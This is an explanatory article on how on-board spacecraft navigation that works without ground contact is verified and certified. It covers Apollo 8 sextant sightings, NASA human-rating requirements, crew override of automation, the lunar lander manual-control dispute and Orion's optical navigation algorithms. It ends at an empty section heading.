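# Verifying and Certifying On-Board Navigation That Works Without Ground Contact

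## Navigation with and without the ground

Spacecraft navigation means working out where a spacecraft is, how fast and in what direction it is moving, and what change of course it needs. On most missions beyond the reach of GPS, people and computers on Earth track the spacecraft by radio, compute its path and send it the result. Engineers call this ground navigation. In on-board navigation, the spacecraft estimates its position and velocity with its own sensors and computers.

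Some vehicles must be able to navigate on board because contact with Earth may fail or come too late. Such a system must be shown to work before a crew depends on it, but the conditions it is meant for are hard to reproduce. The main case here is Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts on NASA's Artemis flights to the Moon. Its optical navigation system, OpNav, uses pictures of the Earth and Moon.

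### How ground navigation works

A navigation team starts from a reference trajectory, the planned path. The real spacecraft drifts off it, because sunlight pushes on it and engines never fire quite as planned. Nobody can see the spacecraft, so the team infers its position from radio signals. NASA's *Chapter 13*, the navigation chapter of the agency's introduction to space flight, describes two everyday measurements:

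- **Range** is the distance from Earth. A ground station adds a coded pulse to its signal, the spacecraft sends the pulse back, and half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. Engineers first subtract known delays, such as the 420 nanoseconds that the Saturn probe Cassini took to turn a pulse round. They knew that delay to within 9 nanoseconds, which is worth a little over a metre.
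- **Doppler** is the shift in the frequency of the returning signal. It gives the spacecraft's speed directly towards or away from Earth.

Neither measurement captures sideways motion. The team infers it using the laws of motion, since very few paths that obey them would fit a large batch of range and Doppler readings taken from several stations over days or weeks. A program called a batch filter calculates what each reading would have been if the spacecraft were on the reference trajectory. The difference between the actual and calculated readings is the residual. The program then adjusts the trajectory to make the residuals as small as possible.

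Analysts guide the program and judge its results. They compare the new estimate with the plan and design a manoeuvre, which is a change of velocity with a set size, direction and time. Spacecraft engineers turn the manoeuvre into commands for pointing and engine firing, test the commands and send them up. If the spacecraft carries its own navigation computer, the ground can also load a new position and velocity into it. Tracking then starts again to find out how the manoeuvre went.

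A crew near the Moon may not be able to wait a few days for better tracking, as an interplanetary probe often can. In *Historical Retrospective on Orion GNC Design* (guidance, navigation and control), Gay, Dannemiller and colleagues give the example of an engine burn that fails behind the Moon, out of radio contact. Ground controllers then need a tracking solution quickly, before the recovery burn grows too large for the remaining propellant.

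In 2009, Orion's navigators said crewed flights would need nine tracking stations; Apollo had used about 13. Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of late 2022, had the three main sites of NASA's Deep Space Network and three extra ones. Ground navigation also needs testing before a mission relies on it. Of the extra sites, only the one in Japan had demonstrated tracking before launch, and formatting problems made the data from the sites in Chile and South Africa unusable during the mission.

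### What disappears with contact

For Orion's designers, losing contact means no telemetry, no voice, no commands and no ground tracking. For navigation, that removes four things at once:

- the radio measurements
- the large computers that process them
- the analysts who would notice an odd residual
- the chance to send a correction if the spacecraft has its position wrong

An on-board system needs substitutes for what the ground provides. Numerical tests, with limits that engineers set before launch, usually replace the analyst. Gay and colleagues point out that designers rely on the ground partly because doing so makes spacecraft simpler and often more reliable. Independence from Earth therefore adds a safeguard, but also complicated software that can fail.

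Many losses of contact are short and planned. Before Artemis II, the first crewed Artemis flight, NASA expected a blackout of about 41 minutes as Orion passed behind the Moon. Good Morning America (2026) put the re-entry blackout at about six minutes. NASA (2026) also reported a brief, unplanned loss of communications soon after an early engine burn in Earth orbit. The ground can prepare a spacecraft for an expected blackout by loading the details of the next burn beforehand. NASA uses the term "permanent communication loss" only when contact never returns and the spacecraft must get home on its own.

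Orion is designed to navigate alone in case it loses contact with the ground. Signal delay is a minor concern at the Moon, because a radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to travel that far. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are. A lander that got into trouble during descent would wait at least six minutes for a reply, and it would have landed or crashed before the reply arrived.

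In other cases the spacecraft must decide within seconds, however good the radio link. NASA's technical requirements for human rating (2023) require a crewed spacecraft to start an abort automatically when it detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically during ascent. These situations call for different evidence, because a capsule coasting home from the Moon has days to collect measurements but nobody on Earth to check them, while an abort system has almost no time to collect any.

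### Automation and autonomy

OpNav is both automated and autonomous, terms that NASA distinguishes although they are often used as synonyms. An automated function runs under automatic rather than human control, while an autonomous one runs without any system on Earth, including mission control. An astronaut who finds the spacecraft's position by hand is navigating autonomously, with little automation. A launch abort can be fully automated while mission control monitors it throughout.

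This definition of autonomy requires only independence from Earth, so the crew can do all the work. NASA's *HR-39*, a page of guidance in the agency's software handbook, also asks developers to consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. This condition is much harder to meet, because a system that relies on an astronaut to navigate may fail if the astronaut is unconscious.

### Uncertainty and the navigation filter

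A spacecraft's state is the set of six numbers that navigators use to describe its motion, three for position and three for velocity. An uncorrected velocity error of a tenth of a metre per second produces a position error of about 35 kilometres after four days, even before accounting for gravity.

Each number in the state comes with a standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how widely the errors scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of them lie within one sigma of the average and 99.7 per cent within three. If there is also no bias, the altitude error exceeds a 3-sigma bound of 3 kilometres in about three cases in a thousand. The equivalent 3-sigma ellipsoid for all three position coordinates together contains only about 97 per cent of cases, so it is worth checking whether a requirement refers to a single coordinate or to the ellipsoid.

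Sigma does not cover bias, an error that pushes every measurement the same way. Holt and Wood report both in *Sextant Navigation on the International Space Station*. In 2018 two astronauts measured angles in the sky with a hand-held sextant, which brings two objects into one view to measure the angle between them. After outliers were removed, one astronaut's errors averaged 19.4 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) with a sigma of 34.2, and the other's averaged 62.8 with a sigma of 53.2. The averages are consistent with light bending in the station's window and a slight misalignment of the sextant. Averaging a hundred sightings by the second astronaut would reduce the random error to about 5 arcseconds but would not reduce the bias of about 63.

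A navigation filter, usually a Kalman filter, combines measurements with a model of how the spacecraft moves. It usually processes measurements as they arrive, unlike the batch filter on the ground. As the filter predicts the state forward in time, the uncertainty grows. When a measurement arrives, the filter compares it with the predicted value and shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference, called the residual. The fraction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are.

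In an invented example, a filter estimates a single number, the distance to the Moon. The prediction has a sigma of 3 kilometres and the measurement a sigma of 4. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36. If the measurement is 5 kilometres larger than predicted, the estimate moves by 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 kilometres. Its sigma falls from 3 kilometres to 2.4, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement alone.

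The same two sigmas give the typical size of a residual, √(3² + 4²) = 5 kilometres. A residual of 40 kilometres would be eight times that, and a filter with an editing test would reject the measurement. Holt and Wood expected such a test to catch the two outliers in their astronauts' sightings.

Real filters track more than the six numbers. *An Overview of the Artemis I Navigation Performance*, by Holt, D'Souza and Wasinger, describes the filter Orion uses between the Earth and Moon. That filter estimates 21 quantities, including biases in the accelerometers and the camera, and small pushes from vents and thrusters. On that stretch it can take corrections from ground tracking or from OpNav, but only from OpNav if communication is permanently lost.

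A filter computes its sigma from error figures that its designers supplied. If those figures are too small, the sigma can keep shrinking while the estimate's actual error grows, and the editing test may then start to reject good measurements. On an ordinary flight, ground tracking would reveal the error. That check is unavailable after a communication loss, so engineers have to establish beforehand that the error figures are right.

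### Verification, validation and certification

A ferry's depth sounder can illustrate the difference between these three terms. **Verification** means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Suppose the sounder is required to measure the depth of water below its sensor to within 10 centimetres. Engineers verify this by lowering it into a test tank, comparing its readings with a tape measure and finding that it complies.

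Then they fit it to the ferry and find that the keel hangs a metre below the sensor, so a reading of one metre means the ferry is touching the bottom. The sounder still meets its requirement, but it does not do what the captain needs. **Validation** means showing that a system does its intended job in its real conditions of use, and here it reveals a fault in the requirement itself.

Once the engineers have corrected this, the maritime authority examines the evidence and approves the sounder for this ferry, in this harbour, below a certain speed. This approval is called **certification**, and with it the authority accepts any remaining risk.

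In *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, Bayt (2024) separates the same functions in human rating, NASA's certification that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people. NASA validates the requirements, verifies that the system meets them, applies experience from earlier programmes and accepts the remaining risk to the crew. The resulting authorisation covers a design for defined kinds of mission within set limits. Before each flight, a separate certificate of flight readiness confirms that the actual hardware and mission plan stay within those limits.

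### Apollo's sextant

On-board navigation to the Moon predates Orion by half a century. In *Man-Machine Design for the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System*, Nevins (1967) called Apollo the first crewed American spacecraft whose crew could navigate with on-board equipment alone. Ground tracking was still the primary method. The crew's job was to confirm that the path was safe and to get home if help from Earth stopped.

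*Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems* (Hoag, 1969) describes the sighting procedure. The computer pointed the two lines of sight of a built-in sextant at a chosen star and at the Earth or Moon. The astronaut aligned the star's image with a landmark or the horizon and pressed the "mark" button, and the computer recorded the angle and time. The computer then used a Kalman filter to calculate how much the sighting would change the estimated position and velocity, and displayed the size of the change. The astronaut accepted or rejected the change, in effect serving as the editing test as well as part of the sensor.

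The Earth's edge made a poor target because the atmosphere blurs it. Designers had planned a light sensor to detect the horizon, but they dropped it after ground tracking became the primary method. Jim Lovell, the navigator on Apollo 8 in December 1968, trained on a simulator instead, where he consistently placed the horizon 32.8 kilometres above sea level. In flight he found it "very indefinite of where to put the star", according to the transcript on Spacelog. Using the spacecraft's position from ground tracking, engineers inferred from his first eleven sightings that he was placing the horizon at about 18.2 kilometres, and they changed the value in the computer. Later in the mission they decided that about 23 kilometres was more accurate, but they didn't update the computer again because they considered the difference too small to matter.

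The on-board estimate of Apollo 8's closest approach to the Moon depended heavily on where the crew took the sightings. The true altitude was about 127 kilometres.

| Stage of the outward flight | Predicted closest approach |
|---|---|
| After an update from ground tracking | 129 km above the surface |
| After 31 sightings on the Earth's horizon | 59 km below the surface |
| After recalibration and 9 more Earth sightings | 172 km above |
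| After 16 sightings on the Moon's horizon | 124 km above |
| After 15 more, closer to the Moon | 125 km above |

For a while, the on-board estimate showed the spacecraft on course to hit the Moon. The sextant read angles in steps of 10 arcseconds. One step corresponds to about 13 kilometres at 259,000 kilometres from Earth, where Lovell took the second group of Earth sightings, and about 4 kilometres at 83,000 kilometres from the Moon. By the end, the on-board and ground estimates nearly agreed. Controllers considered using the on-board estimate for the burn into lunar orbit, but they loaded the ground's figures because they had no strong reason to depart from the plan.

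On the way home, Lovell took 138 sightings as a backup. Engineers later used them in a simulation without help from the ground. The simulation estimated the angle of entry into the atmosphere at 6.38 degrees below horizontal, compared with 6.48 from ground tracking. Both were within the safe range of 6.0 to 7.0 degrees. The estimated rate of change of altitude differed from the ground's figure by 72 metres per second, which exceeded the conservative limit of 61.

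Hoag nevertheless concluded that the system's ability to bring a crew home "seems clearly demonstrated". Lovell had stopped taking sightings 16 hours before entry, but a crew without ground contact would have continued. When engineers added the remaining planned sightings to the simulation, the altitude-rate error had a sigma of 12.5 metres per second and a bias of 8 metres per second. Three sigma plus the bias is about 46 metres per second, well within the limit.

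That argument is reasonable, but the flown sightings alone do not support it. The result within the limit came from simulated sightings with assumed errors, including a bias of 4 kilometres in the height of the horizon. The horizon height in Apollo 8's computer was off by nearly 5 kilometres, even after a correction that relied on ground tracking. A crew that lost contact before the correction would have used the simulator's horizon height, which was off by about 10 kilometres.

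## The requirement that a crewed spacecraft can work without Earth

A spacecraft that carries NASA astronauts must be able to perform its critical functions autonomously, with no communication with Earth. The rule is requirement 4.3.9 of NASA's 2023 technical requirements for human rating (NASA-STD-8719.29). It applies to every function whose loss would be catastrophic, which broadly means that it would kill or permanently disable someone on board.

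Requirement 4.3.9 covers navigation without mentioning it, because a crew returning from the Moon must enter the atmosphere within a narrow range of angles, only one degree wide for Apollo 8. Requirement 4.7.3 covers it more directly, since a crewed spacecraft must be able to abandon its mission on the way to the Moon or in lunar orbit and return safely to Earth, again autonomously. It could hardly do that without a way to find its own position. NASA does not specify the sensor, the accuracy or how many days the system must last, so each programme has to work these out for its own vehicle.

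Neither requirement assumes that the crew is incapacitated, and NASA's *Autonomous Operation*, the HR-39 handbook page that mentions that case, is only guidance. NASA does have a binding rule for that case during ascent from the Moon. Under HEOMD-003, the requirements document by Bayt, a lander that has begun its ascent must be able to finish it without help from the crew or from outside, because the acceleration might briefly incapacitate the astronauts.

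### What HEOMD-003 adds

HEOMD-003 has its own version of the autonomy rule in requirement 5.2.10. The requirement uses the term "autonomous-from-Earth", which avoids the usual confusion with automation, and its note settles some questions that 4.3.9 leaves open.

Controlling a hazard may not require autonomy if the hazard develops slowly and a spacecraft that can take the crew home is present. For example, if the air filter in a lunar habitat were slowly failing and only engineers on Earth could diagnose the fault, a crew that lost contact could still leave. This exception is of little use to the designers of the return vehicle, because the crew depends on its navigation to get home.

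The note also extends autonomy to functions that support contingencies and aborts. The goal is to cover 100 per cent of cases, but each programme determines the actual coverage. A further goal is to make critical functions fully independent of external control. In HEOMD-003, "shall" marks a binding requirement that a programme must verify by a stated method, and neither goal is a "shall" statement. A programme could therefore meet 5.2.10 with a vehicle that handles most, but not all, emergencies without Earth.

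### Which rules apply to Orion

The Orion capsule, its Space Launch System rocket and their ground systems come under an older directive, NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C, 2017), rather than HEOMD-003.

That directive originally contained both the certification process and the technical requirements. NASA later decided to keep technical requirements out of its directives, so in 2023 it copied these requirements unchanged into NASA-STD-8719.29. Orion's obligation to work without Earth is therefore the same in both documents. The agency's experts also proposed many changes, which NASA put off until a later revision meant to fit its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships.

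| Document | Vehicles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPR 8705.2C | Orion, its rocket and their ground systems | Effective July 2017; original expiry date July 2022; active in June 2026 |
| NASA-STD-8719.29 | Systems under NPR 8705.2 | First edition, December 2023; active in June 2026 |
| HEOMD-003, Revision B | Other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit, such as lunar landers and surface habitats | Effective May 2024 |

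The 2017 NASA directive has passed its expiry date, but in June 2026 GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, still listed it as active and most current. GlobalSpec gave the 2023 NASA standard the same status.

NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* lists 14 requirements from the 2023 standard that software developers must meet in addition to the rules for the agency's highest software class. The list includes requirement 4.3.9 but omits the autonomous return from lunar orbit because the handbook classes it as an abort capability. This exclusion is odd, since software would carry out much of such a return on a modern spacecraft.

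### From requirements to a signed certificate

NASA uses the term "design reference mission" for each kind of mission that a human rating covers. All four functions of human rating, from validating the requirements to accepting the remaining risk, relate to that mission.

Programme managers and NASA's technical authorities first decide together which requirements apply. The technical authorities are specialists who oversee engineering, safety and health, and their funding is separate from the programme's. Bayt sorts the supporting standards into three types. A programme must follow Type 1 documents exactly as written, but there are currently none. The mandatory standards, including NASA's software engineering rules, are all Type 2, so a programme may propose an alternative and use it if the technical authorities accept it as equivalent.

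To show compliance, a programme submits 23 kinds of evidence over five stages of review. The evidence includes plans for testing critical software with deliberately injected faults, an analysis of human error and the results of test flights. According to Bayt, test flights show how the hardware, software and crew work together in space, and they check the mathematical models that engineers rely on for conditions a normal flight will not reach. A journey home without ground contact is one of those conditions, so much of the confidence in it has to come from models. Programmes also calculate the probability of losing a crew and compare it with a limit, but Bayt cautions that this figure is not enough by itself to show that a system is safe.

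NASA now requires every crewed spacecraft to give recovery forces its position after landing, a rule that reflects experience with the Soyuz. When the sixth crew of the International Space Station came home, a failure put their Soyuz capsule into a ballistic entry, a steep descent with little steering. It landed short of the target zone and could not give recovery forces an accurate location, which left the crew in what NASA calls "a survival situation". Engineers then added a location system, which worked when another crew made a ballistic entry on Expedition 15.

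Some risk remains when a spacecraft comes up for certification, from hazards that nobody can fully control and from requirements that the design does not meet. For Orion, the NASA Administrator grants the certification. For systems under HEOMD-003, the head of the exploration directorate requests certification and is accountable for accepting the risk, and NASA's Associate Administrator grants the certification.

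Before each flight, managers review anomalies from the previous flight and look for changes to the design, manufacturing or testing. The programmes involved, Flight Operations and the technical authorities must then all endorse the certificate of flight readiness.

A spacecraft needs a new human-rating certificate after a substantial change to it or its operation, or when building, testing or flight reveals a gap in the old certification that raises the risk. The programme manager, any technical authority or the director of the Johnson Space Center can require recertification, and the new review covers only the affected parts. For optical navigation, a new orbit alone might raise the question of recertification, because it could change how large the Moon looks to the camera and how the Sun lights it.

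NASA has long worried that people would read too much into a human-rating certificate. In 2010, Spaceflight Now reported that the agency had renamed its requirements for commercial flights to low Earth orbit. Spokesman Michael Braukus explained that if NASA called a vehicle human-rated, people might think it was safe for the Moon or Mars, when "the certification is tied to a specific mission". Astronauts can also fly in a vehicle before it is certified, as they did in Boeing's Starliner. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reported that NASA was uncertain when the capsule would obtain its human rating.

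NASA is also reconsidering its reliance on long lists of requirements. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, propose that the agency first state how much risk it will accept on a mission. The developer would then build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays within that limit. They note that demonstrating a level of safety directly would require flying a very large number of equivalent missions. NASA will not have even a handful of flights home without ground contact to use as evidence, so some argument of this kind seems unavoidable for on-board navigation.

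### Why identical computers can fail together

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. The rule applies to the system as a whole, so not every part needs a duplicate. Structural parts such as the walls of a pressure vessel are exempt if they have enough margin, and technical authorities can agree to other exemptions.

Emergency equipment does not count towards a spacecraft's failure tolerance. A launch escape system, for example, may save the crew from an exploding rocket but does not prevent the explosion. An early return using the spacecraft's normal systems can count, so the ability to navigate home after losing contact may form part of its failure tolerance as well as meeting the autonomy rule.

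Carrying several identical computers that vote works well against hardware faults. In a hypothetical example, each of three computers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a hardware fault on the way home. The vote fails only if at least two computers fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million.

Now suppose the navigation software divides by the number of points it finds on the Moon's edge, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a picture in which it finds none. All three computers would receive that picture, divide by zero and stop, so the chance of losing all three is also one in a thousand. A fourth or fifth computer would not reduce it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Bayt describes it as the "most insidious" way for flight software to fail, because the usual way to isolate a bad computer is to find the one that differs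 from the rest.

Of the three responses HEOMD-003 permits, Bayt prefers a backup that can control the hazard by itself and does not share the error, for instance because it runs on different software. If the danger develops slowly enough, a programme may instead plan to restart or repair the software in time. It has to work out how long the crew would have and include the recovery plan in its hazard report.

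The remaining option is to accept the risk, which a programme may do if a backup would be unreasonable, or for periods of flight in which a catastrophe would happen before any recovery was possible. The programme must still explain how it has made the error unlikely, and it needs a design that can recover the software from any faulty state. The 2023 standard does not list these options, but it requires developers to provide some way of limiting the harm from hazardous software behaviour, on the grounds that it is hard to prove complex software free of such behaviour.

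The time a crew has to restore navigation depends heavily on the stage of the mission. During a coast of several days back from the Moon, a navigation computer could fail for an hour and still recover well before the next engine burn. During a landing, an hour's outage would be fatal. A programme could reasonably rely on a restart during the coast, but for the landing it would have to provide a different backup or accept the risk.

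Ground tracking and OpNav use dissimilar measurements, since radio signals and pictures of the Moon are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. But between the Earth and Moon, corrections from both go into the same on-board navigation filter. Bayt gives the example of backup systems that differ in every way except that all their power runs through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. An error in the filter software could have a similar effect on both navigation methods.

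### Override and manual control

NASA requires automation that can act without people but that people can overrule. Under requirement 5.3.2 of HEOMD-003, the crew must be able to override high-level software decisions, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Under 5.4.1, they must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand. The 2023 standard has equivalent rules. In both documents, NASA also asks for remote control by people, usually in mission control, where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.

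Under Bayt's test for manual steering, astronauts must be able to bypass the automated guidance and command any flight path that the control system can produce. Choosing from a menu of options in the guidance software does not qualify. The most robust solution is an independent control system that is unaffected by failures in the main one. The rule does not apply under parachutes, or in roughly the first 30 kilometres of a launch, where the limits on the rocket's path are so tight that a pilot could only follow the guidance.

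Automation and human override are easy to combine when events unfold over hours, because the software does the work and a person can step in if something looks wrong. They conflict when there are only seconds to act. During launch, the spacecraft must start an abort by itself if it detects an approaching catastrophe, but the crew must also be able to prevent that abort. An astronaut who prevents an abort saves the mission if the alarm was false, but may die if it was real.

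One of NASA's requirements is that a spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after another system has failed. This protects the crew if someone presses the wrong switch, but it may not protect them if an astronaut deliberately overrides the automation because the display is wrong. A navigation error would produce that kind of display, so the value of the right to override depends on how accurate the crew's information is.

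Manual steering cannot replace navigation either. Bayt notes that it is unsafe without tools such as displays, instruments and windows. A pilot hovering over the Moon can see a boulder and steer away from it, but the view is much less helpful between the Moon and Earth. An astronaut there could fire the engine by hand in exactly the intended direction and still be unable to tell by eye whether the capsule will meet the atmosphere at a survivable angle. If a crew loses contact with Earth, manual control protects them against bad guidance and bad control software, but they still need a good estimate of their position.

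### The dispute over the lunar landers

SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander to carry Artemis astronauts to the Moon's surface. The projects are expected to cost more than $18 billion through the 2030 fiscal year, according to *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, a March 2026 report by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency. Each company designs its own vehicle for a fixed price, but NASA remains responsible for the crew's safety.

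The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's Starship lander meets the intent of the manual control requirement. They called manual control "a key element of [the Human Landing System programme's] human rating certification", as quoted by ArcaMax. The disagreement appeared to be growing. According to *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026), the auditors reported that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". Blue Origin had not yet decided on its manual controls.

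Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and both developers have largely kept quiet about the landers. The article attributes to SpaceX the argument that its landing automation is robust, but cites no statement from the company. According to the auditors, SpaceX acknowledged the requirement and said it was committed to meeting it, so the disagreement seems to be about what would satisfy the requirement.

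There is a serious case for relying on automation, because a computer reacts faster than a pilot. NASA already accepts that manual control is pointless during the first part of a launch, but that exemption depends on the tight limits the atmosphere imposes, and the Moon has almost no atmosphere. The auditors cited Apollo, whose crews used backup manual controls in every landing. Six successes with a much smaller vehicle and far cruder computers do not show that a modern lander needs a pilot. A better argument for manual control is that one error could stop every computer, provided that the manual system does not depend on the same software.

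Flight tests may not resolve the question. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, an article on SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the auditors criticized the uncrewed demonstration landings because they will not follow "test like you fly", the principle of testing a vehicle as it will operate on the real mission. Even a perfect uncrewed landing could not show how well an astronaut would take over from a failing computer. The stakes are high because NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon or in space, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026).

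In late February 2026, shortly before the audit came out, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit ahead of the first landing. The crew could try the lander's controls on that flight, though not over lunar terrain. A later NASA OIG summary still describes the manual control question as a disagreement. The agency's safety panel has also pressed NASA about how much refuelling the landers need. SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) reported that concern in October.

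If NASA concludes that Starship does not meet the requirement and SpaceX does not change the design, the lander could still fly with a waiver. Under HEOMD-003, the head of the exploration directorate would have to endorse the waiver. NASA's chiefs of safety, engineering and health and the director of the Johnson Space Center, or their delegates, would each have to agree to the added risk to the crew.

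## How Orion finds its position from pictures of the Earth and Moon

If an Orion crew permanently loses contact with Earth, a single black-and-white camera that photographs the Earth or the Moon becomes the main source of navigation measurements. Each body has a known size, so its size in the picture gives the distance, and its place in the picture gives the direction. In *Artemis I Optical Navigation System Performance*, Inman, Holt and colleagues say they believe OpNav, Orion's optical navigation system, is the first of its type to do all of this on board without human help.

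### One pass a day

In *Orion Optical Navigation Progress Toward Exploration Mission 1*, Holt, D'Souza and Saley explain that designers fixed the camera to the spacecraft to avoid the weight and machinery of a movable mount. The whole spacecraft therefore has to turn to photograph the Moon.

Orion normally coasts with its tail to the Sun, which keeps its temperature stable, and pointing the camera usually means turning away from that attitude. Designers therefore limited photography to two hours in every 24. They schedule these sessions, called passes, before engine burns, when the spacecraft most needs an accurate position.

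Inman (2024), in *Demonstration of the Orion Optical Navigation System on Artemis I*, gives the timeline of a pass. The camera warms up for an hour so that its detector reaches a steady temperature, then photographs stars for ten minutes. The spacecraft takes up to 15 minutes to turn towards the Earth or Moon and stop wobbling, and the camera then takes pictures for two hours. The camera then switches off, and the spacecraft returns to its tail-to-Sun attitude.

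At one picture every 30 seconds, a full pass produces about 240 pictures. Between passes, the on-board estimate depends on the filter's model of how the spacecraft moves.

Engineers chose the target for each Artemis I pass before launch, based on its distance and how the Sun would light it. The target also has to fit in the picture, which covers 19.5 by 15.6 degrees. The Moon fills the shorter side when the camera is about 12,800 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and the Earth fills it when the camera is about 47,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre.

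### Calibrating on the stars

A picture gives a direction only relative to the camera. To turn that into a direction in space, Orion uses two star trackers, which are cameras that work out the spacecraft's attitude by recognising patterns of stars. They sit on the same rigid bench as the OpNav camera, but the angles between the trackers and the camera can change slightly during launch or when the bench heats up. The lens can also change, which alters how it bends straight lines in the image.

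The ten minutes of star photography measure both effects. The spacecraft sweeps the camera across about 20 degrees of sky. The software finds the centre of each star in the pictures and uses the attitude from the star trackers to match it to a star in a catalogue. It then adjusts its camera model until the predicted star positions match the measured ones as closely as possible. The model includes five numbers for lens distortion, and the same procedure estimates the angles between the camera and the star trackers.

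On Artemis I, those angles had shifted by around 100 arcseconds since they were measured on the ground. Each pixel covers 28.2 arcseconds, so the shift was about three and a half pixels. Without the correction, the position estimate for a spacecraft 252,000 kilometres from the Moon would have been about 120 kilometres to one side of its true position.

The OpNav camera depends on the star trackers for attitude, so a fault in them would also affect OpNav. *Orion Optical Navigation* (Prokop, 2021) describes a plan to reduce this dependence from Artemis II onwards with software that finds the attitude from the camera's own pictures of stars.

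### Finding the sunlit edge

The exposure has to be right before the software can measure the Earth or Moon, because an overexposed disc spreads into the surrounding sky and looks too large. Engineers had never operated the camera in space, so their table of exposure times was an educated guess. After each picture, the software checks the brightness of the pixels along the disc's edge and lengthens or shortens the next exposure.

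The software then removes the lens distortion and looks for the sunlit edge of the disc. It cannot use the opposite side, where the bright surface fades gradually into night. According to *Optical Deep space Instrument for Navigation* (2024), which describes a later instrument that uses the same approach, the software scans the picture along parallel lines in the direction of the sunlight. It looks for a jump in brightness that persists, as it would at the edge of a large bright body, because a star would produce only a brief spike.

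This locates the edge only to the nearest pixel, which is too coarse, but the brightness of the pixels gives a more precise position. If the sky has a brightness of 10 and the Moon 110, an edge pixel with a brightness of 35 is about a quarter Moon and three-quarters sky, so the edge crosses it about a quarter of the way in from the Moon's side. Technicians locked Orion's lens slightly out of focus because spreading the light over several pixels makes it easier to locate the edge to within a fraction of a pixel.

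Orion uses a more robust version of this idea, which Renshaw and Christian (2020) describe in detail in *Subpixel Localization of Isolated Edges and Streaks in Digital Images*. The software takes a small patch around each rough edge point, typically five or seven pixels square, and calculates weighted sums of its brightness, called Zernike moments. One moment, A₁₁, gives the direction the edge faces. After adjusting for that direction, the software uses the ratio of another moment, A₂₀, to A₁₁ to find how far the edge lies from the centre of the patch.

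For a perfectly sharp edge, the ratio equals that distance in units of half the patch's width. The contrast between Moon and sky multiplies both moments equally, so dim and bright edges give the same ratio. Real edges are blurred over a few pixels, so Renshaw and Christian model the edge as a ramp of known width and correct the ratio for that width.

Some of the points will still be wrong, for example because a solar panel is in view or radiation has struck the detector. Johanning and D'Souza (2018), in *Testing of the Orion Optical Navigation Image Processing Algorithms*, show that the software filters them out with a method called RANSAC. It computes a solution from a few random points, counts how many other points fit it, and repeats. The software then keeps the solution that fits the most points and discards the points that don't fit. Orion's software runs RANSAC once on a coarse set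 of edge points and again on the entire sunlit edge.

### From edge points to a position

Orion next uses the Christian-Robinson algorithm to turn the edge points into a distance and direction. The algorithm needs no first guess and finds the answer in one calculation. It grew out of the geometry that Christian and Robinson (2016) worked out in *Observations of the Geometry of Horizon-Based Optical Navigation*.

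The Earth is slightly flattened, and its outline in a picture is an ellipse whose centre is not quite in the direction of the Earth's centre. A sphere is much simpler because every line of sight that grazes it makes the same angle with the line from the camera to its centre. The algorithm therefore rescales space so that the ellipsoid becomes a sphere with a radius of one, solves the problem there and converts the answer back. This works because rescaling keeps straight lines straight, and lines that just touch the ellipsoid still just touch the sphere.

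The algorithm has four steps.

1. It converts each edge point, with pixel coordinates u and v, into a line of sight: **x** = K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ. The matrix K contains the camera's focal length, pixel size and image centre.
2. It rotates each line of sight into the body's own axes and rescales it: **s** = DT**x**. T is the rotation, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/a, 1/b and 1/c, where a, b and c are the body's three radii.
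3. It shortens or lengthens each **s** to a length of one, giving **s′**, and finds the vector **n** for which **s′**ᵀ**n** = 1 at every edge point. Stacking the **s′** vectors as the rows of a matrix H gives H**n** = **1**, where **1** is a column of ones. There are usually far more points than the three unknowns in **n**, so the algorithm takes the least-squares solution, **n** = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ**1**.
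4. It calculates the position of the body relative to the camera: **r** = TᵀD⁻¹**n** / √(**n**ᵀ**n** − 1).

The formula in step 4 follows from the geometry of the sphere. Let θ be the angle between the grazing lines and the line to the sphere's centre, and let d be the distance to the centre in units of the sphere's radius. Then sin θ = 1/d. The condition in step 3 makes **n** point at the centre with a length of 1/cos θ, so **n**ᵀ**n** − 1 equals tan² θ. Dividing **n** by tan θ gives a vector of length 1/sin θ, which is d. D⁻¹ then restores the body's true size and shape, and Tᵀ rotates the result back into the camera's axes.

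At 252,000 kilometres, the Moon is 145 of its own radii away. The angle θ is 0.395 degrees, and the length of **n** is about 1.000024. All the information about distance is in the 0.000024 above one, so slight errors in the edge points matter a lot.

The camera has its own computer, which sends the range and two bearings to the main flight computers. If x and y are the body's offsets across the picture and z is its distance along the camera's line of sight, the bearings are x/z and y/z. The star trackers supply the attitude, and a stored table gives the Moon's position at the time of the picture. Subtracting the measured vector from the Moon's position gives the spacecraft's position. Prokop describes a rule the developers applied to all of OpNav's results, that it is better to send nothing than a result outside its accuracy limits.

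### The iterative method

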